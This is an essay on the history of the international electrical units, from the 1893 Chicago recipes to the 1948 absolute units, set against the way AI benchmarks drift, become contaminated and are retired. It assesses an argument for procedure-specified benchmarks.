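# From the international volt to AI benchmarks: replacing reference standards that drift

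## Units, standards and benchmarks

The volt, the ohm and the ampere are units for measuring electricity. Between 1893 and 1948 scientists changed the basis of the volt several times. They tied it first to a chemical cell, then to a column of mercury and a deposit of silver, and finally to the units of length, mass and time. An AI benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence system can do. Benchmarks seldom stay useful for long, so researchers keep having to replace them. According to one line of argument, the remedy is to stop tying AI measurements to particular test questions, just as metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, stopped tying electrical units to particular standards.

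### Measuring a table

Suppose someone measures a table with a tape measure and reads 1.8 metres. The table's length is a *quantity*. ISO's *Quantities and units*, a chapter of the official vocabulary of metrology, defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference together. Here the number is 1.8 and the reference is the metre. The metre is a *unit*, an amount of length that people have agreed to compare other lengths with. Its *definition* is the statement that fixes how long it is. A *realization* of the unit is an experiment that turns this statement into a physical length, which can then be compared with other objects.

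Realizations tend to be slow and expensive, so a national laboratory might perform one occasionally, use it to assign lengths to a few very stable steel bars, and compare everything else with the bars for the next several years. Keeping the unit this way between realizations is called *maintenance*. The tape-maker's reference is linked to the bars by a chain of comparisons, and metrologists call such a chain traceability when it is documented. If the bars shrink a little over ten years, new tapes will come out slightly short too, although the definition has not changed. A change over time in the value of a standard is called *drift*. Metrologists often state it in parts per million (ppm). On the table, 100 ppm, or 0.01 per cent, is about a fifth of a millimetre.

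The word "realization" also has looser uses. *Measurement standard*, an entry in the same vocabulary from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), lists three procedures called realization. A laboratory can work from the definition, set up a highly repeatable physical effect and use that as its standard, or adopt an object as the standard. Only the first is realization in the strict sense, which is the sense that contrasts with maintenance.

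A reference can be a procedure instead of a unit. To find the Rockwell hardness of a piece of steel, a technician presses a hard point into it under a set load and reads off a number that depends on how deep the point went. ISO classes hardness as an *ordinal* quantity, along with the octane number of petrol and the strength of an earthquake on the Richter scale. Values of an ordinal quantity can be put in order, but their differences and ratios have no physical meaning. Steel at 40 on the Rockwell scale is harder than steel at 20, but it can't be called twice as hard.

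### An object, a recipe or a constant

The edition of the SI Brochure that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes is a guide to the International System of Units. It lists the sorts of definition that metrologists have used for the basic units: a property of an object, a specific physical state, an idealized experimental prescription, and a constant of nature. The two in the middle both amount to a recipe, since each describes conditions that a laboratory has to produce. That leaves three kinds, and the metre has passed through all of them, as BIPM's *Historical notes on the development of the International System of Units* (2019) record. (BIPM is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris.)

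From 1889 the metre was the length of one particular bar of platinum-iridium. Such a bar is an *artefact standard*, an object or group of objects whose own property fixes or carries the unit. The unit's definition and realization are then the same thing, which is simple to understand but exposes the unit to loss, damage and change. If the bar had contracted, it would still have been exactly one metre long by definition, and objects that had not changed would have measured longer in metres.

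Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder at the BIPM. When metrologists compared the cylinder with its official copies between 1989 and 1991, the median difference for the original set had reached about 25 micrograms, or 0.025 ppm. The comparison could not show which of them had changed, because the cylinder was one kilogram by definition.

In 1960 an international conference redefined the metre in terms of the wavelength of a particular radiation from krypton-86. Any laboratory that could produce the radiation and count its wavelengths could then make a metre without sending anything to Paris. This is an example of a *reproducible standard*, a written recipe from which any laboratory can build the standard. Its weak point is the building step because, according to BIPM, nobody can realize such a definition more accurately than they can produce the conditions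 it specifies.

Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, which sets the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. A definition of this third kind fixes the numerical value of a constant of nature and leaves the choice of experiment open. A laboratory may time a pulse of light, measure a frequency and calculate the wavelength, or use an equation that nobody has discovered yet. The distinction between this kind of definition and a recipe is not perfectly sharp. The definition of the second, for instance, still depends on one specified transition in the caesium atom, even though the frequency of that transition is one of the present system's seven defining constants.

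### Volts, ohms and amperes

An electric current is a flow of charge, and the ampere is the unit of its rate. The volt is the unit of the electrical push that drives the current (engineers call this push voltage or electromotive force), and the ohm is the unit of the resistance that a wire or other conductor offers to it. Ohm's law connects the three quantities:

V = I × R

where V is the voltage, I the current and R the resistance. A 12-volt battery connected across a resistance of 4 ohms drives a current of 3 amperes.

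Under Ohm's law, only two of the volt, ampere and ohm need to be defined. The third follows, because one volt is the push that drives one ampere through one ohm. If a committee defines all three separately, the law becomes V = k × I × R, and somebody has to find the coefficient k by experiment. An international congress in Chicago defined all three separately in 1893, using a mercury column for the ohm, a deposit of silver for the ampere and a chemical battery, the Clark cell, for the volt. Silsbee (1949) points out in *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units*, the US National Bureau of Standards' history of the system, that under such definitions k will not in general be exactly one.

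The *international units* are based on these reproducible standards, and laboratories used them until the end of 1947. *Absolute units* are derived from length, mass and time through the laws of electromagnetism. In the older system of centimetres, grams and seconds, the absolute ampere is 0.1 of the electromagnetic unit of current, the absolute ohm is 10⁹ units of resistance, and the absolute volt is 10⁸ units of electromotive force. Since 0.1 × 10⁹ = 10⁸, Ohm's law holds with a coefficient of exactly one. Here "absolute" means only that the unit has a simple numerical relation to the mechanical ones, not that it is free of error.

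Laboratories had to maintain their standards under either system. Measuring a current or a resistance in absolute terms was difficult and slow, as was setting up a mercury column. Between such experiments, the Bureau maintained its ohm with a group of sealed wire coils and its volt with a group of chemical cells. According to Silsbee, staff compared the cells with one another about once a month and the coils usually at least once a year. They assumed that the group's average had not changed since the last comparison, assigned each member a new value relative to that average, and removed any member that had drifted too far from the rest.

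### How a benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, shows the parts of an AI benchmark. An *item* is one question or task, together with its rule for marking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page on its own runs of the test, describes 500 items. Each comes from a problem report about one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a change that solves the problem. To mark the answer, a program applies the change and runs a set of tests on the result.

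The score is usually the share of items that the model gets right. If sᵢ is 1 when the model passes item i and 0 when it fails, the score on n items is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

so a model that passes 400 of the 500 scores 80 per cent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the word *metric* for a function of this kind, and warns that evaluators may confuse the metric with whatever they originally set out to assess.

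The formula leaves open, among other things, which items to include and how to score repeated attempts. Epoch AI runs only the 484 items that it has validated on its own computers. Our imaginary model with 400 passes out of 500 would score between 79.3 and 82.6 per cent on a list of that length, depending on which 16 items were left out. Repeated attempts matter because a model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. An item that a model passes 30 per cent of the time adds 0.3 to the sum if the evaluator averages over attempts, but an average of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, if the evaluator allows ten independent attempts and counts any success.

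Software sends each item to the model in a particular wording, collects the answer, passes it to the marking program and keeps a log. For programming tasks, it also includes a *scaffold*, which gives the model tools such as the ability to open files and run commands. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date come from different instruments, even where the items are the same.

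*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies further sources of variation. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. A model's score depends on how much reasoning the evaluator allows. The same model may also have materially different capabilities when served by different companies. Where no program can check an answer, a second language model often marks it, and the guide tells evaluators to test these marks against human ones. It therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, the host, the code and all the settings alongside the score.

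NIST, which maintained the American volt with chemical cells under an earlier name, now also works on AI evaluation. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide in January 2026, describes such tests as a common measurement instrument and notes that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. Terms in this field have not settled either. The draft guide calls a set of tasks an "evaluation", and notes that others often call it a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. The argument from precedent relies on the second usage.

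A score can be used to measure how well a model did on a benchmark's items, or to estimate how well it would do on the much larger population of questions that the items are supposed to represent. In a separate report on statistics, NIST calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy", and estimates the second for 22 models on three well-known benchmarks. People who ask whether a model is good at programming generally want to know its generalized accuracy, rather than how it did on those 500 problem reports in particular.

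To *retire* a benchmark is to stop treating its scores as evidence of what new models can do, though anyone may still run it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announces one such retirement. The company had published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 because of increasing *contamination*, the exposure of models in training to a benchmark's items or answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Another common reason to retire a benchmark is *saturation*, when the best models all score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Other developers don't have to follow OpenAI's recommendation. In contrast, an international committee set the date on which the absolute electrical units came into force, 1 January 1948.

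### The argument from precedent

It is easy to see why people who evaluate AI look to metrology for help. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) complains that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, found that few of them even attempt traceable calibration, meaning a chain of comparisons like the one behind the tape measure. The electrical units look like a case in which a field had a comparable problem and solved it. Put as premises, the argument runs:

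1. Metrologists dropped the old electrical units because laboratories could not reproduce their standards exactly.
2. The replacement units depended on no particular item, and they ended drift.
3. AI benchmarks fail in a relevantly similar way.
4. A procedure that names no items can specify an ability.
5. Such a specification would resist drift and contamination.

Evaluators should use *procedure-specified benchmarks*, which consist of rules for making, running and marking items, instead of benchmarks that have a fixed list of items.

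Premise 1 is a common short account of what happened in 1948. "Item" in premise 2 has to cover coils and cells as well as the prescribed column of mercury, while in premise 4 it means a test question. "Drift" also changes meaning, from a change in a standard's value to a change over time in what a given benchmark score indicates about ability.

The argument holds only if "relevantly" in premise 3 means that the failures are alike in whatever respect made the electrical remedy work. Two instruments can both go wrong over the years for unrelated reasons, and then the remedy for one doesn't show how to fix the other.

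Premise 4 is a claim about what is possible. It is easy to picture for a very narrow ability. For example, "adds two ten-digit numbers that a program has drawn at random" describes a test without listing any sums. A program that produces new test items on demand is a *generator*. Premise 4 extends the idea to abilities such as programming or scientific reasoning. Premise 5 is a prediction about how the resulting tests would behave, and it could be false even if premise 4 is true.

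Premises 4 and 5 do not mention electricity, so both could be true even if the history in premises 1 and 2 is wrong. The proposal would then have to rest on evidence from AI alone. But if premise 4 is false, evaluators have nothing to build, even if the historical parallel is perfect.

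## Reproducible standards: the volt from 1893 to 1911

A reproducible standard consists of a written specification of what to build and a number that people agree to assign to the result. The specification of the mercury ohm describes a column of mercury, and the number is one ohm. The quality of a standard depends on how closely the results agree when independent laboratories build it. If the standard is meant to match an absolute unit, the results may agree very well and the assigned number may still be wrong. A committee can correct the number by vote, but that won't make the results agree if laboratories get different ones from the same specification.

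According to the Bureau of Standards' *Electric Units and Standards* (1916), a fundamental standard needs permanence above all, which can come either from an object that stays constant or from a recipe that people can repeat. Electricians tried both approaches in the nineteenth century. In early telegraphy, each company had its own standard of resistance, and engineers mostly expressed electromotive force in units of the Daniell cell, a zinc-copper battery (Jayson, 2015). In 1848 the physicist Jacobi sent copies of one wire to the leading physicists of the day so that they could all measure resistance against it. The British Association for the Advancement of Science later distributed platinum-silver alloy coils, after measuring the original coils in absolute terms. In 1878 the physicist H. A. Rowland showed that the Association's value was wrong by more than 1 per cent, and every copy had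 the same error. Werner von Siemens had instead proposed a recipe in 1860, defining his unit as the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section, at 0 °C.

Recipes became more attractive in the 1880s, when electricity began to supply light and power. Silsbee recounts that power stations, factories and laboratories were opening in many countries and needed to measure volts and amperes as well as ohms. No national laboratory existed to check their instruments until Germany founded one in 1887, followed by Britain in 1899 and the United States in 1901. Most laboratories could not make absolute measurements, but with a good recipe, an isolated laboratory could buy glassware and chemicals and make its own volt standard.

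The international units were therefore written procedures from the start. Like a benchmark specified by a procedure, they named no particular object, so their history is evidence about written procedures at least as much as about objects.

### The three recipes of 1893

Delegates from ten governments met at the International Electrical Congress in Chicago in 1893. After deliberating for six days, they recommended a recipe for each of the three units.

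The ohm was the resistance, at the temperature of melting ice, of a column of mercury 106.3 centimetres long, with a constant cross-section and a mass of 14.4521 grams. Mercury is easy to purify, and its resistance is high for a pure metal and changes little with temperature. A conference in 1884 had set the length at 106 centimetres. Most of the best measurements already pointed to 106.3, but the delegates adopted only the figures they were sure of. Siemens had specified the cross-sectional area of his column, but the Chicago definition gave the mass instead, which a laboratory could find by weighing the mercury.

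The delegates defined the ampere using the silver voltameter, which measures current despite its name. A platinum bowl holds a solution of silver nitrate, and a silver plate hangs in the liquid. When a current flows, silver dissolves from the plate (the anode) and settles on the bowl (the cathode). The mass deposited is proportional to the charge that passes. The congress set the rate for one ampere at 0.001118 grams per second, or about 4.02 grams an hour. Its specification also required a bowl at least 10 centimetres across and a solution of about 15 parts silver nitrate to 85 parts water. Because small pieces of silver break off as the plate dissolves, users had to wrap the plate in pure filter paper, fastened at the back with sealing wax.

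The congress's choice for the volt was the Clark cell, a battery that Latimer Clark had recommended as a standard in 1872. One electrode is mercury, under a paste of mercurous sulphate, and the other is zinc in a saturated solution of zinc sulphate. The congress set the cell's electromotive force at 1.434 volts at 15 °C. It left the instructions for building the cell to a committee, which never reported. The US National Academy of Sciences published a set for American use in 1895.

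A Clark cell's voltage depended on its temperature and on how the cell was prepared. The Bureau's later figures for a well-made cell are 1.43250 volts at 15 °C and 1.42637 at 20 °C, a fall of about 0.086 per cent per degree. Wolff and Waters, in *Clark and Weston Standard Cells*, describe another problem, discovered by the British physicist Lord Rayleigh. Above about 40 °C, zinc sulphate changes into a different crystal form, which can persist long after the cell has cooled and give it an abnormal voltage. Older instructions prescribed heating the ingredients to boiling, so laboratories that followed them probably usually got abnormal cells.

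### One definition too many

Suppose a laboratory builds all three standards. It passes a steady current through a voltameter and through a resistance that it has measured against the mercury column. It then compares the voltage across the resistance with a Clark cell. If the voltameter gains a mass of silver m in a time t, the current is m/(zt), where z is 0.001118 grams per ampere per second. If the voltage across the resistance R exactly balances the cell, then by Ohm's law the cell's electromotive force is

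E = I × R = mR / (zt)

Every quantity on the right comes from the mercury and silver recipes or from a clock, so E is measured by experiment. But the congress had already fixed E at 1.434 volts. If the experiment gives any other value, the laboratory has two different volts, one from the cell and one from the mercury and silver.

New experiments soon showed that 1.434 was too high by nearly a tenth of a per cent, and Germany adopted 1.4328 volts. The two figures differ by 0.0012 volts, or about 0.08 per cent. Keeping all three Chicago recipes would have required a coefficient in Ohm's law of

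k = 1.434 / 1.4328 = 1.00084

so that one ampere through one ohm would produce 1.00084 volts. Kind (1978), in *Az elektromos mértékegységek fejlődése a SI rendszerben*, calls this fault "over-determination". The German law of 1898 avoided the problem by defining the volt through the ohm and the ampere and leaving the cell out. Britain, France, Canada and the United States had already put the cell into law. The British order did not even qualify the cell's value as approximate. These laws also defined the ampere twice, as a tenth of an absolute unit and as a rate of depositing silver.

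The gap was small, but it had commercial consequences. Engineers usually measured a current by passing it through a known resistance and comparing the resulting voltage with a standard cell. A discrepancy in the volt therefore produced the same percentage discrepancy in the ampere and about twice that in power, which is voltage times current. The Bureau of Standards' *Announcement of a Change in the Value of the International Volt* (1910) reports that an American customer ordered precision wattmeters with guaranteed accuracy from a German manufacturer. The manufacturer forgot to allow for the difference between the two countries' volts. One instrument just exceeded the permitted error, and the customer rejected it.

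### London, 1908

Delegates at a preliminary conference in Berlin in 1905 agreed to define only two units independently. They also heard a German proposal for an international bureau to make mercury standards and distribute them to every country, but according to Kind, the guests were not prepared to agree to it. Delegates from more than twenty countries attended a formal conference in London in October 1908.

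They first separated the absolute units from the international ones, which the Chicago resolutions had confused with each other. They then made the international ohm and the international ampere the primary units, keeping the old numbers but writing them as 106.300 centimetres and 0.00111800 grams per second to show that they were exact. The international volt was now derived from the other two units, which made k equal to one by definition.

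The conference replaced the Clark cell with the Weston cell, which uses cadmium and cadmium sulphate instead of zinc and zinc sulphate. Near 20 °C the Weston cell's voltage changes by about 0.004 per cent per degree, roughly a twentieth of the Clark cell's change. Unlike Clark cells, it does not crack or form gas at the amalgam electrode. The standard cell was now a secondary standard, meaning that laboratories had to find its voltage by experiment from the ohm and the ampere. The conference gave the Weston cell a provisional value of 1.0184 volts at 20 °C.

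The London scheme removed the inconsistency, as any other choice of two standards would have. But it used no constant of nature. The ohm still depended on mercury in a glass tube and the ampere on silver nitrate in a platinum bowl, and any error in the ampere caused by the silver procedure now produced the same proportional error in the volt.

The mercury recipe called for at least five tubes, each filled at least three times, and gave a formula for the small extra resistance at the ends. National laboratories in six countries later built columns to the definition, and their results agreed to about 20 ppm. By contrast, the delegates could not agree on how to operate the silver voltameter, because those who had used it most had had such different experiences with it. They still fixed the rate of deposit to six significant figures. The Bureau of Standards thought it illogical to state the exact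 mass of silver before agreeing on how to deposit it, but most delegates expected any later correction to be slight.

### The cell or the silver?

Almost everyone accepted the ohm as one of the two primary units, but discussion over the choice of the other "waxed violent", in Silsbee's words.

The Bureau of Standards wanted to define the volt directly by a standard cell. Laboratories already relied on cells to keep their units from one year to the next, while hardly anyone used the silver voltameter for practical work. Specifying a cell would save an experimental step and keep the voltameter's uncertainty out of the volt. The Bureau's *Precision Measurements of Resistance and Electromotive Force* (1910) reports that silver voltameter results differed by several hundredths of a per cent, sometimes even when the same investigator made the measurements, and that nobody knew why. If the London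 conference had chosen the volt, the delegates would only have had to agree on a value for the Weston cell.

Supporters of the ampere replied that scientists could measure current in absolute terms more directly than voltage. For current, they used a current balance, which weighs the force between coils of wire carrying the current, whereas they had to calculate an absolute value for the volt from separate measurements of current and resistance. The voltameter also had a history going back to Michael Faraday in 1834, and many delegates believed it was the simpler instrument.

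By 1908 the cell had the stronger claim to reproducibility, since carefully made Weston cells agreed to about 10 ppm. But according to Wolff and Waters, the cell and the voltameter had been about equally reproducible before the Chicago congress. Kahle, a physicist at the German national laboratory, then made Clark cells that were reliable to a few hundred-thousandths of a volt, but he used a single sample of mercurous sulphate. Towards the end of 1900 the laboratory tried a sample from another source, and the new cells settled several tenths of a millivolt above the old ones. One later study attributed most of the variation in commercial samples to grain size, with finer grains giving a higher voltage. The good agreement within one laboratory had been weak evidence of reproducibility, because all the cells shared an ingredient that the recipe did not fully describe.

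When the choice was made in 1908, the specification for the voltameter was less developed than the one for the cell. By 1916 the Bureau of Standards, which had argued for the volt, accepted that further research had brought the voltameter to the same order of accuracy as the cell.

### Washington, 1910

The International Technical Committee's *Report to the International Committee on Electrical Units and Standards* (1912) lists the five values for the Weston cell that the Bureau had in March 1909. All assume the same rate of deposit for silver, but the measurements used different barriers to keep loose silver from falling off the anode into the bowl.

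| National laboratory | Barrier | Weston cell at 20 °C, in volts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Silk and porous cups | 1.01834 |
| United States | Porous cups | 1.01837 |
| Britain | Filter paper | 1.01843 |
| United States | Filter paper | 1.01863 |
| France | Filter paper | 1.01879 |

The values span about 440 ppm. The British laboratory had found substantially the same result with porous cups as with filter paper, which cast doubt on the paper as the apparent cause. The Bureau's director, S. W. Stratton, and its chief physicist, E. B. Rosa, proposed that the people who had obtained these values work together in one laboratory until they found the reason for the differences. Four American engineering societies gave $500 each towards the travel. W. Jaeger came from Germany, F. E. Smith from Britain and F. Laporte from France, and they worked in Washington with Rosa and his colleague F. A. Wolff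 from 4 April to 25 May 1910.

In the main experiments the delegates connected ten voltameters in series, so the same current flowed through all of them. At first, each delegate set up his bowls the way his own laboratory did. They ran about half an ampere for two hours, which deposited slightly more than 4 grams of silver in each bowl, and then weighed the bowls. Any error in measuring the current would have affected every bowl equally, so a difference in mass between two deposits had to come from the chemistry or the handling.

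Ten deposits made with filter paper were on average 151 ppm heavier than 24 deposits made without it from the purest solutions. On 4 grams of silver, this is about 0.6 milligrams. The Bureau's own research had shown that the paper changes the solution chemically, which leads to excess silver on the bowl. Laporte pointed out that the paper's effect always appeared to be the same under given conditions, so voltameters with filter paper were as reproducible as the others, even though their results were too high.

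The Chicago recipe defined the ampere and prescribed filter paper, so the mass of silver it yielded for one ampere was correct by definition and could not be "too high". Rosa answered that the voltameter depends on Faraday's law, under which equal charges deposit equal masses of silver. If two bowls in one circuit both satisfy the recipe but gain different masses, the recipe has defined two amperes, and something other than the charge must be affecting the silver. The delegates unanimously excluded the filter-paper results when they calculated the value of the cell.

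Details other than the paper also affected the deposits. When the silver nitrate was slightly impure, 13 deposits in large bowls averaged about 150 ppm heavier than 18 deposits in small ones. The nitrate was pure by ordinary standards, and only a newly introduced chemical test detected the impurity. Two deposits made with new silk, which the experimenters had washed but not soaked for long, were nearly 300 ppm too heavy. Thirteen made with well-soaked silk were normal on average, though Rosa suspected that two opposite errors were cancelling.

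On 7 May, Smith's solution gave results about 80 ppm higher than usual and turned out to be slightly alkaline. He had prepared it carefully, and fresh samples had passed the tests. He concluded that the solution had probably reacted with the glass of some new storage bottles, where it had stood for up to two weeks. Neither the Chicago nor the London recipe gave any reason to suspect the bottle. AI tests specified by procedure have the same problem, because a procedure can control only the conditions already known to matter.

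### A number without a finished recipe

Rosa wanted the committee to agree on uniform specifications that ruled out every known source of error. He argued that the voltameter is useful only if different observers who follow the same specification get the same result. Jaeger preferred to permit several types, compare them and derive a value for the Weston cell that was good to one part in 10,000. He did not think it was the committee's task to propose a single type. Jaeger and Laporte also thought the evidence too thin to exclude silk or to set a limit on acidity. Rosa gave way and moved to postpone the specification until each laboratory had done more experiments. The motion passed unanimously.

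The committee could still agree on a number, because the disputed details hardly affected the fourth decimal place. Rosa's mean for 70 deposits was 1.018310 volts with all weighted equally, and 1.018302 with those from slightly impure solutions given half weight. Laporte averaged a different selection of 40 and also got 1.0183. They recommended 1.0183 volts, expecting that a finished recipe would change the silver result by no more than a few parts in 100,000.

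The delegates also had to decide which Weston cells this number should apply to. They compared 104 cells: 15 from Germany, 34 from Britain, 15 from France and 40 from the United States. Laporte proposed a simple average of all the normal cells, which would have given the American group the most weight. Jaeger persuaded the committee to average each national group first and then take the mean of the four. The French group was 9 microvolts (about 9 ppm) above this mean, and the American group was 9 microvolts below it.

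The committee also tested mercurous sulphate, the cell's most troublesome ingredient. The delegates exchanged samples, and each built three cells from every sample, making 48 in all. This arrangement should have revealed any difference caused by the maker or the material. Apart from several abnormal cells, the 48 agreed very well, which is much better evidence for a recipe than agreement among many cells built by one maker from one sample.

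For the ohm, the committee took the mean of the German and British units, which differed by only 10 ppm. The mercury columns on which these units were based were older than the London conference and did not meet all of its conditions. The committee therefore acknowledged that nobody had yet strictly realized the international ohm, and hoped that laboratories would soon do so.

The new value of the Weston cell took effect on 1 January 1911. Until then the United States had used 1.019126 volts at 20 °C, Germany 1.0186 and Britain 1.0184. With a small correction for the difference between the American cells and the international mean, the change made the American volt larger by 84 parts in 100,000, although the cells themselves stayed the same. A lamp that gave 16 candlepower at 110 volts on 31 December gave the same light at 109.9 volts the next day, and a load of 50 watts now measured 49.92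 watts.

The old American value rested on the Chicago figure of 1.434 volts for the Clark cell. On the new basis, a Clark cell built to the old American legal specification measured 1.43280 volts, the value Germany had chosen in the 1890s. The change of 1911 thus removed the 0.08 per cent discrepancy that the third recipe had introduced in 1893.

The Bureau of Standards did not expect the international volt to change again. The delegates had taken their coils and cells home with newly assigned values, so every participating country started from the same units. Researchers, particularly at the Bureau, later found more sources of error in the voltameter and worked out definite procedures for using it, but according to Silsbee no official body ever adopted the specification. The ampere was still officially defined by the silver voltameter, but from 1911 onwards cells and wire coils maintained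 the units in practice, and any drift in them would change the volt.

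## Drift, and why the international units were dropped in 1948

From 1911 to 1947 laboratories kept the volt with coils and cells, although its official basis was still mercury and silver. Premise 1 of the argument from precedent is that metrologists dropped the old units because laboratories could not reproduce the mercury and silver standards exactly. But much of the trouble that laboratories recorded in those 37 years came from the coils and cells.

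### Keeping a unit in a group

The US Bureau of Standards owned more coils and cells than it needed and chose a primary group of them to maintain each unit. Silsbee describes how, at each comparison, staff assumed that the group's average had not changed. If one member's value had changed much more than the others', they replaced it with a reserve that had a good record. They therefore knew only at the end of each period which coils or cells had maintained the unit during it.

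A slow drift is harder to catch, because at any single comparison it may look like ordinary scatter. Suppose a primary group has ten cells and one of them loses 5 microvolts a year. After four years it has lost 20 microvolts, and the average of the ten has fallen by 2. The staff have kept assigning the average its old value, so their volt has shrunk by about 2 ppm, and every voltage they measure comes out too high by the same proportion. Once they notice the bad cell, they can drop it and carry on from the previous comparison, which leaves most of the error in the unit, or they can go back to before the drift began and work forward from the other nine cells. Silsbee calls the second method "recapturing the unit". It corrects the volt but makes it jump on the day of the correction.

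The Bureau corrected its volt in 1933, 1937 and 1944, raising it by 4.6, 0.8 and 1.1 microvolts. Failing cells always lose voltage, so without these corrections the errors would have accumulated in one direction. Coils can drift either way, and the Bureau simply carried the ohm forward from the previous comparison. Any resulting change was too gradual to recognise in the records.

Healthy cells were very steady. Between 1919 and 1933, the voltages of 18 of the primary cells changed by an average of only 5 microvolts relative to the group, half rising and half falling.

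### A drift that the whole group shares

All these figures describe changes relative to the group's average, so they can't show whether the average itself moved. For example, four coils that each had a resistance of exactly one ohm ten years ago could have had either of two histories, with changes given in ppm.

| Coil | True change, history 1 | True change, history 2 | Change relative to the average, in both |
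|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +12 | +2 |
| B | −1 | +9 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +11 | +1 |
| D | −2 | +8 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | +10 | 0 |

The staff can only compare the coils with one another, so in both histories they find the figures in the last column and conclude that the coils have been steady. They are right in history 1, but in history 2 their ohm has grown by 10 ppm, so they will measure a visitor's coil of exactly one ohm as 0.99999 ohms. Adding more coils of the same kind would not help, because their average would also rise by 10 ppm.

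A group of standards protects a unit from drift only if its members drift in different directions. Silsbee attributes the apparent constancy of the American ohm between 1909 and 1932 largely to good luck. The resistance of some of the Bureau's coils rose by as much as 4 ppm a year, presumably because the alloy was corroding. The resistance of others fell, perhaps because strains in the wire were slowly relaxing. The two effects happened to nearly cancel across the Bureau's ten coils. The German and British laboratories used only four coils each, and both had apparently chosen coils whose resistance tended to rise.

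To detect a shared drift, a laboratory needs to compare its group with something unlikely to drift in the same way. In 1925 the Bureau made six new cells from fresh materials, and their average was only 12 microvolts above that of the cells from 1910. The Bureau also compared its cells with the British ones. The British laboratory regularly discarded its old cells, so its group averaged about six years of age, while most of the American cells averaged over twenty. If cells lost voltage steadily with age, the American and British volts should have moved apart, but after 1925 the difference between them stayed within 7 microvolts of its average. The Bureau also made coils of pure gold and platinum, which it did not expect to age like the alloy in its ordinary coils, but by 1947 the insulation on the gold and platinum coils had deteriorated too far for precise work.

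The silver voltameter provided a better check. Researchers used the same type in Washington in 1912 and in Berlin in 1931, and found that the American volt had stayed the same to within 10 ppm. Different types of voltameter could disagree, but using one type repeatedly under closely controlled conditions also repeats its errors, so a change in the result suggests that the cells have changed. This made the silver voltameter more useful for detecting drift than for defining the ampere.

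### Comparisons between countries

Laboratories could also check their groups against those of other countries. At first they did so only when an American scientist crossing the Atlantic for another reason agreed to carry coils and cells. From 1932 the BIPM organised regular comparisons between six national laboratories. Each laboratory measured its coils before they left and after they returned, and attributed any difference to gradual drift during the journey. Some coils hardly changed, but others, which had passed through many laboratories and travelled halfway round the world, changed by as much as 80 ppm.

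According to Silsbee, the units of the six countries never varied by more than 0.01 per cent, or 100 ppm, between 1911 and 1947. The largest correction was to the German volt. By 1931 it was clearly moving away from the British and American volts, so the German laboratory invited P. Vigoureux from Britain and G. W. Vinal from the United States to Berlin. They brought cells and coils of known value, and the three laboratories made a long series of silver deposits with several types of voltameter. The Germans then raised their volt by 82 ppm. In 1935 the French laboratory raised its volt by 76 ppm and reduced its ohm by 69.5 ppm, because both differed from the other countries' units.

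The French relied on comparison with other laboratories. By Silsbee's count, laboratories used the mercury and silver definitions to readjust a unit only four times in the whole period. Mercury columns led the British to reduce their ohm by 30 ppm and the Germans to reduce theirs by 33 ppm. (Silsbee's summary and his detailed account give different years for these two changes.) Silver deposits led the Germans to correct their volt and, around 1930, the Russians to correct theirs. Each time, the laboratory was correcting for drift that had accumulated in its own coils or cells.

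The drift of the international units is therefore poor evidence for premise 1. Laboratories could use the recipes, though imperfect, to measure how much the objects had drifted. A laboratory that had kept only its coils and cells would have had to rely on those of other laboratories, as the French did.

Comparing one group of objects with another can also mislead. After the Second World War, the BIPM's staff assumed that their reference coils had kept rising at 0.95 ppm a year, their prewar estimate. Combined with a new comparison, this assumption implied that the American ohm had grown by 7.5 ppm since 1939. A separate comparison showed that the British and American ohms had moved 16 ppm apart, and dividing that change equally between them gave an American increase of 8 ppm. The two estimates agreed closely, but both were wrong. When asked to explain the gap, the British laboratory found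 that some of its own coils had drifted, and it recovered its earlier unit. The laboratories finally accepted that the BIPM's coils had stayed constant and that the American ohm had grown by only 0.9 ppm. Silsbee calls the agreement between the two wrong estimates a "strange coincidence" and cites it as a reason for having an absolute standard.

### The reasons for the change

Absolute units were older than the international ones. A British Association committee had recommended them in 1863, so Kind describes the 1948 decision as one to "reintroduce" them. Lord Rayleigh, president of the 1908 London conference, had doubts about the mercury ohm even as he asked the delegates to adopt it. Before putting the resolution to the vote, he told them that the mercury column might be "a fifth wheel to the coach", since absolute measurements had already become so precise.

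Silsbee argues that later developments proved Rayleigh right. The recipes had been meant for isolated laboratories. Once national laboratories offered testing, someone in San Francisco could send a cell or a coil to Washington and get it back with a certificate, for a small fraction of the time and cost of setting up a voltameter or a mercury column. Smaller countries could use the same services. Most laboratories no longer needed to reproduce the standards themselves.

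The recipes also had physical limits that nobody had known about in 1893. Natural mercury is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Because the definition gave the mercury column's mass instead of its cross-section, a column of heavier isotopes would have to be thinner, so its resistance would be higher. This hardly mattered in practice because samples of mercury from very different sources had almost the same density. The problem was more serious for silver, which has two isotopes in nearly equal amounts that electrolysis can separate. Silsbee estimated that a slight excess of the lighter isotope could make a deposit 100 ppm too light. Fine silver particles in the solution and foreign matter trapped in the deposit caused further errors.

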